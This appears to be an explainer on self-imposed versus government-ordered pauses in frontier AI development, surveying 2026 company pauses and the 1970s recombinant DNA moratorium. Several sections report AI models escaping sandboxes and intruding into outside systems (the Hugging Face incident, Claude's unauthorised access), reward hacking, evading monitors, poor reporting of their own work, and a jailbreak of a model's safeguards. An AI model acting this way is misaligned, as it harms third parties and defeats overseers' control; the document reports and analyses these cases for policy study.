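# Government-imposed and self-imposed pauses on AI development: how they differ and what each would need to work

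## What is a pause in AI development, and who can impose one?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training AI models, using them inside the company that built them, or selling them to the public. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. A company can decide to pause by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they delayed training runs in autumn 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A government can also order companies to stop. The two kinds of pause may look identical from outside for a few weeks, but a company that wants to resume can end its own pause, while a government order would still bind it.

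### How companies make and use a frontier model

Work on a new model usually starts with pretraining. The company runs a very large body of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring system grades the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff then use the model internally, including for AI research, often before the company releases it to customers. Both staff and customers rely on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, which uses the same chips that training needs.

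Most of this work can continue during a halt to pretraining. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, but smaller research projects continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the delay's effect using a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. His median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

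Restrictions on internal use have a larger effect in the same modelling. Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland projects that if a company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The uncertainty is wide, and the comparison is not quite fair because it sets a single delay against a wait that recurs with every model. Still, researchers and their AI tools can keep finding improvements while a pretraining run waits, whereas a waiting period on internal use deprives them of the newest tool each time.

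Stopping a model's release protects the public from its misuse and costs the company sales, but does not by itself prevent the company from using the model to build the next one. The US government intervened at the release stage in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

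Stopping inference would switch off products that people already rely on. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could instead impose a pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for frontier training. The group admits that the scheme has gaps, because companies might stockpile training data for later and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

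### Who decides

In a self-imposed pause, one company stops on its own terms and restarts when it chooses. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an example. In a coordinated pause, several companies agree to stop together without a legal order. No such formal agreement existed on 19 August 2026, when the technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) described the industry as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Competition law may be one obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back risk breaking it.

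A mandated pause is one that a government imposes and enforces with penalties. It can bind every company in the jurisdiction, including those that saw no need to stop, but it may not bind companies abroad. Several governments can also impose a pause together, by treaty or through matching national laws. A pause that covers a whole field or jurisdiction, whether by agreement or by law, is called a moratorium.

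In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sorts his proposals roughly by who would act. A company acting alone can give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries can agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he thinks they will need government support. Democratic governments can then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

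Many arrangements fall between a private decision and a public order. Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, and the company calls it an experiment. The day Amodei announced it, he also proposed a federal law that would impose a longer wait on every frontier company. If Congress passed such a law, the daily work of Anthropic's researchers might change little, but the company could no longer drop the rule when it became inconvenient.

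A company may also promise less when it expects a regulator to enforce its promises. SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with the law and kept its older voluntary policy as a separate document. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi took this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one text for the law and another "for real".

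A self-imposed pause can gain some legal weight even without an AI law. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in the October prospectus for its stock market listing. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the delay but accepts that something has changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk comes from misleading investors, and it would not oblige Anthropic to keep delaying the run.

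### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known demand for a pause. The open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

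The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than much of the argument about it implied. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. Because nobody could directly measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", it suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above some threshold. It also concedes that the regulation FLI hoped for would take longer than six months. The pause was meant to give companies time to coordinate and to channel political will.

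The companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure, while governments took up AI with new urgency, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so in his view there was little to learn from studying them. He runs a company that would have had to stop, but his objection is serious, and any later proposal has to answer it. The institute later went further, with a letter demanding a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that this letter had over 50,000 signatories.

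On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the figure as 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

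The signatories wanted the ability to brake if needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and did not ask for a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they were a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google (1.9 per cent).

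The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed on the grounds that a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. An outside critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, accused the drafters of "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures, which is probably right. The list is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but the milder wording makes it weak evidence of whether they would accept any particular use of that option.

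### Pausing and pacing

The 2026 statement popularised the word "pacing", which people use loosely. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, objects that the term is vague and could cover many different policies. The AI Futures Project offers a working definition of pacing as moderating when AI models above a given level of capability come into existence within a jurisdiction. By that definition, a pause is one of several ways to pace AI development. Under the group's own scheme, companies would have to devote 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to openly published safety research, so capabilities would still advance, but more slowly. Raising the share for outside customers to 100 per cent would turn the rule into a pause.

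Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing more sharply. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also announced Anthropic's delay to pretraining. The delay is consistent with his position because Anthropic paused only one stage of development, in order to pace the whole process.

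Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety work will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects to need many years, far more than the American lead over China allows, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Neither has a measurement that would settle the question. Thezvi points out that one of Amodei's objections, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, applies to a pause by one side, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that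 included every relevant party.

### Five tests for any pause

Because AI developers compete, it matters who a pause covers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

Outsiders may not be able to see a breach. The Tech Trenches post complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The consequences of a breach also depend on who can punish it, which means customers, employees and investors for a self-imposed pause, and a regulator or a court for a government-imposed one.

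A pause also needs an end point. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. Anthropic has set January as the end of its delay but will extend it if the company itself judges that its security work has fallen short.

The last test is who accepts the decision as legitimate. Signatories of the 2023 open letter objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders". Critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others are trying to catch up. For government orders, the AI Futures Project warns that officials with discretion to decide which company is too risky could use that power against a company they dislike.

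| Test | A pause by one company | A pause ordered by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Do the company's closest rivals keep training? | Which companies and activities fall under the order, and who remains free to continue abroad? |
| Whether others can see a breach | Does anyone outside know the original schedule and have access to the training records? | Can inspectors tell forbidden training from permitted work on the same chips? |
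| What a breach costs | What would the company lose if it quietly resumed? | Do the penalties outweigh the gain from resuming, and would the government really impose them? |
| What ends it | Has the company published a date or condition, and can it change its mind? | Does the order lapse by itself, or must someone lift it? |
| Who accepts it as rightful | Why should the public, or the shareholders, trust the managers' judgement? | Do companies, courts and voters accept the government's authority and its reasons? |

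## What pauses have AI companies made so far?

The best-documented pauses come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly all date from 2026. The table covers halts to training, testing and internal use, as well as decisions to hold back a finished model. It includes one suspension that the US government ordered, because customers lost access just as they would in a voluntary one. Most of the dates and reasons come from the companies themselves.

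| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Who outside could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude model | Doubts about safety, fear of starting a race | Release, about six months | Work inside the company | No known check | Anthropic released it |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release, open-ended | Development | The public could see that it was not on sale | A safeguarded model, Fable 5, followed in June |
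| Anthropic's training environments, April 2026 | Flawed training tasks | Changes to the environments, about a month | Repairs and tests | No known check | A rebuilt review process |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government order | All access, 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's other models | Government and customers | The government lifted the order |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Training of the latest models meant for release, two weeks | Smaller runs and safety tests | Outsiders reviewed the incident | Stronger containment and monitoring |
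| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face incident and early results on Astra | That run, until 28 August | Smaller runs | No known check | OpenAI's own decision |
| OpenAI's work on Astra, from 7 August | Signs of critical hacking ability | Work outside the most secure systems, case by case | Work on other models | OpenAI published usage figures | Each project's move to secure systems |
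| Anthropic's tests and training, summer 2026 | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Some hacking tests; risky training environments for several weeks | Other training | Anthropic planned an outside review of the incidents | New monitors and rules for testers |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, 11 days | Security tests | No known check before the restart | OpenAI's tests and repairs |
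| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within its instructions | Release, permanently | Work on a replacement | The public could see that it was not on sale | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | A higher safety standard | The run, at least six weeks | Smaller research projects | Outside evaluators inside the company | Due in January 2027, unless Anthropic extends it |
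| Anthropic's wait before using new models | Concern about AI speeding up AI research | Capability research with each new frontier model, 14 days | Safety and security research | Outside evaluators inside the company | The wait runs out |

### Delays before the summer of 2026

In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei believes the delay had real commercial consequences, which is plausible given how much attention ChatGPT received. But he was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, and both the length of the delay and the reasons for it rest on his word.

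Anthropic also said in April 2026 that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to fool the scoring system instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic saw signs of this in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when a preview version of Mythos began addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer" even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

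By spring, Anthropic staff were producing training environments (tasks with their scoring systems) faster than they could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found faults in over 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. The freeze was closer to a stop for repairs than to a pause on AI development, but it let the company find faults it had missed while working at full speed.

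### The government order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

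The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This evidence comes from the company subject to the order, but Anthropic named the models, so others could repeat the test.

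Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect halt all new releases by frontier developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

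Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

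The law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the order to Anthropic as an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic could still train other models under the order, but its foreign staff could no longer use its two newest ones. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 the same month under softer pressure, after the government asked it to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal.

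### The Hugging Face incident

The main trigger for the summer's halts was an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, and later attributed the break-in to stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

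OpenAI had been running the models in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had not named those four. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it.

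Such behaviour can come from persistence as much as from skill. In a separate account of a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, the walled-off space in which a model runs code. The newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

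### OpenAI's summer halts

OpenAI's first step, on 20 July, was an emergency shutdown of the service that runs code during training, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each affected project before letting it resume.

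OpenAI also made a more deliberate pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tested its research environments for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks had ended but while its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

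The third restriction applied to Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Work on Astra could then continue only in more secure research environments, and many projects stopped until staff had moved them there.

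OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later reported what happened to the chips. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had used roughly a quarter of the total before the restriction, and that the total then fell by only about 2 per cent. They cover only one week and one kind of work, but they are the best direct evidence so far of how little a halt to one model may slow a company that can put its chips to other uses. The other models were less capable, so the restriction probably did slow work on Astra itself.

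OpenAI has also introduced rules for smaller pauses. A suspected breach of a critical security boundary now triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets the company interrupt one dangerous run early without stopping the others, but OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it watches.

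Astra went on sale in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of a new test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test, and a later incident that month suggests that it did not establish whether the company's other models would stay within their permitted targets.

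### Anthropic's halts after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

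Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments remained suspended pending a manual review or a better monitor.

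Suspending training probably mattered more than suspending tests. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, an outside critique, called the testing halt relatively minor and the training halt more expensive, though smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

An experiment by Anthropic also suggests why flawed environments justified a pause. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and was willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic does not claim, however, that flawed environments were the sole cause of the July incidents.

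After its own checks failed to find the problem in time, Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A company that relies on such audits to decide when to pause may therefore pause too late.

### OpenAI's September pause and the scrapped model

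OpenAI made repairs over the summer, but in September one of its research models used a configuration error to get around network limits and gain some access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, the broadest halt of the year. Afterward, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

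The pause is over, but the public learned this only on 23 October, more than three weeks after training restarted. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had some access to the evidence, but OpenAI alone decided when training could restart.

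In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its newest model. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within what it was authorised to do and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI does not appear to have given the model a limited release. It scrapped the model and announced GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, less than two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

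OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models throughout its pauses. Around the time of Astra's September launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. Willison noted that both ranked above Astra on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, where Astra only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google and Business Today. These dates show that OpenAI's pauses did not lead to an industry-wide pause. They do not prove that the pauses made OpenAI lose its place, since companies plan releases months ahead.

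### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining and, unusually, did so before the run was due to resume. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic made this decision separately from its standing pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind, which it had dropped earlier in the year.

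Anthropic set aside the extra weeks for safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That number doesn't show how many serious weaknesses remain. Before adopting a major change in training methods, Anthropic will also assess whether humans can still monitor a model trained that way.

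Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail by six to 12 months. Lifland's estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities is much smaller, but the two views are compatible, because the company may lose several weeks to its competitors without much delay to the technology overall.

The 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work, and Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it over time. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down too. According to UA.News, the federal law Amodei proposes would make other companies wait about 60 to 90 days with significantly more powerful models, at least four times as long as Anthropic has agreed to wait on its own.

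Anthropic has begun working with the outside "embedded evaluators" that Amodei proposed in September. They may be able to see whether researchers respect the wait, although thezvi thinks the companies are not yet giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

### Patterns in the record

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's summer halts were short, partial, prompted by incidents and reported by the companies themselves. The other pauses fit this description only in part.

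The companies' halts to training were short, mostly lasting weeks. When they chose to hold back a release, the delay tended to be longer. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months, and GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. Apparently, a company can withhold one product for a long time more easily than it can leave its researchers and chips idle. All the halts were partial, and even in September OpenAI described stopping internal use, not its paid service.

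Incidents prompted only about a third of the cases in the table. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what it could do, OpenAI restricted Astra after preliminary test results, and both of Anthropic's November measures were precautions. Companies have sometimes acted before any visible harm, which counts in favour of self-imposed pauses. But the November measures followed months of public incidents and pressure, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with fewer incidents and less pressure.

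Nearly all the reports of these pauses came from the companies themselves, often late. Anthropic described its April freeze at the end of August. The Fable 5 order is the clearest exception, since the government knew what it had ordered and could tell whether Anthropic complied. Self-reporting may also be incomplete. KTVU's list of the year's incidents includes three intrusions by Google's Gemini into other people's systems in May. Google disclosed them in September, and only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. A company that can keep an intrusion quiet for four months could presumably also end a pause without telling anyone.

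## What happened when other technologies were halted?

The pauses by AI companies are too recent to show how well a halt lasts over years, but pauses in biology and nuclear testing have longer records. In 1974, molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Influenza researchers paused some of their work in 2012, and the US government stopped funding similar work in 2014. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Since 2015, scientists have urged one another not to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. This section covers recombinant DNA in the most detail because the same research went through a voluntary pause, funding conditions and a local law within three years.

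### Recombinant DNA and the letter of 1974

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, described how recombinant DNA experiments worked in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). A researcher extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both with bacterial enzymes, which leave ends that fit together, so the fragments can join when mixed. One of the two DNAs serves as a carrier, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium). It takes the foreign fragment into a host cell, which copies the foreign genes along with its own as it multiplies. Researchers had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

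Much of the worry came from the choice of *E. coli* as the host. Strains of it live in the human gut and can exchange DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a bacterium that escaped with genes from a tumour virus might spread them widely. Nobody had evidence that this would happen, and in 1976 NIH still knew of no case in which the technique had created a hazardous agent.

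Scientists at a conference in July 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and the Academy chose Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to head a committee. Berg had already given up his own experiment with tumour virus DNA. Time's *Doomsday* reported that he was shocked to learn that other scientists who were asking for plasmids planned the same kind of experiment. His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and agreed to ask everyone to wait.

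The letter appeared in Science on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
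- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not defer, the broader class of experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

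The request was much narrower than the 2023 open letter on AI, and it came from people whose own research it would limit. Its 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, whose experiments it cited.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so that can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still fairly credible, because academic biologists earn credit by publishing, and one who secretly did an experiment covered by the moratorium would have gained little until announcing it. An AI company can benefit from a secretly trained model without publishing anything, by using it in its own research.

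### Asilomar and the end of the pause

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, under what conditions.

Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* proposed four levels of barriers, matched to the estimated risk. Researchers at the lowest level would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest level would require air locks, showers on leaving, lowered air pressure, and treatment of exhaust air and waste. The standards would be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved.

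The plan combined physical barriers with weakened organisms. Participants realised that biologists could breed bacteria and plasmids that barely survived outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". With these organisms, researchers could join animal virus DNA to plasmids in a moderate-risk laboratory, work that the 1974 letter had deferred outright. Participants thought some other experiments were too dangerous for any facility then available: those using DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

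The 1974–75 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and ended with a plan for resuming work. The plan included using bacteria weakened so that they would be unlikely to survive outside the lab. AI developers do not yet have an equivalent safeguard, as the sandbox escapes during OpenAI's September pause showed.

### From promises to funding conditions

NIH used the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules while a committee wrote more detailed ones. On 23 June 1976, NIH announced guidelines that took effect that day in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all (NIH, 1976). A researcher who broke them would lose NIH funding.

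The NIH guidelines were stricter than the rules agreed at Asilomar. Putting a segment of the monkey virus SV40 that does not cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid required only minimal containment under the Asilomar wording, but one of the two highest levels under the NIH guidelines. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) listed six classes of experiment that nobody was to do for the time being. The classes added since Asilomar included making plant diseases more virulent and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. Each permitted experiment with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* required a specified level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. By January 1977 NIH had certified a weakened strain of *E. coli* for EK2, for use with either of two plasmids.

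NIH said it did not simply leave the Asilomar agreement in place because scientists who ignored it faced no penalty, and NIH expected the high level of voluntary compliance to erode with time. NIH was defending its own rules, so it was not a neutral judge, but Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time and had little liking for regulation, later gave a similar account. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists" by the spring of 1976. That was less than two years after the letter, in a field with no record of open defiance.

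NIH also considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research. It rejected the idea partly because other funders in the United States and abroad could still pay for the work. It also feared that the United States would lose its influence over safety rules elsewhere, since many countries were using the NIH guidelines as a model. Opponents of a unilateral AI pause now make much the same argument. It was somewhat persuasive in the 1970s because other governments also wanted rules, and Britain was writing its own at about the same time.

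Because the original guidelines were enforced through funding, they bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later imposed them on the researchers they funded, but a company using its own money could still ignore them. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could cover all research in the country. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none became law. Health Secretary Joseph Califano then asked regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration, to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to companies.

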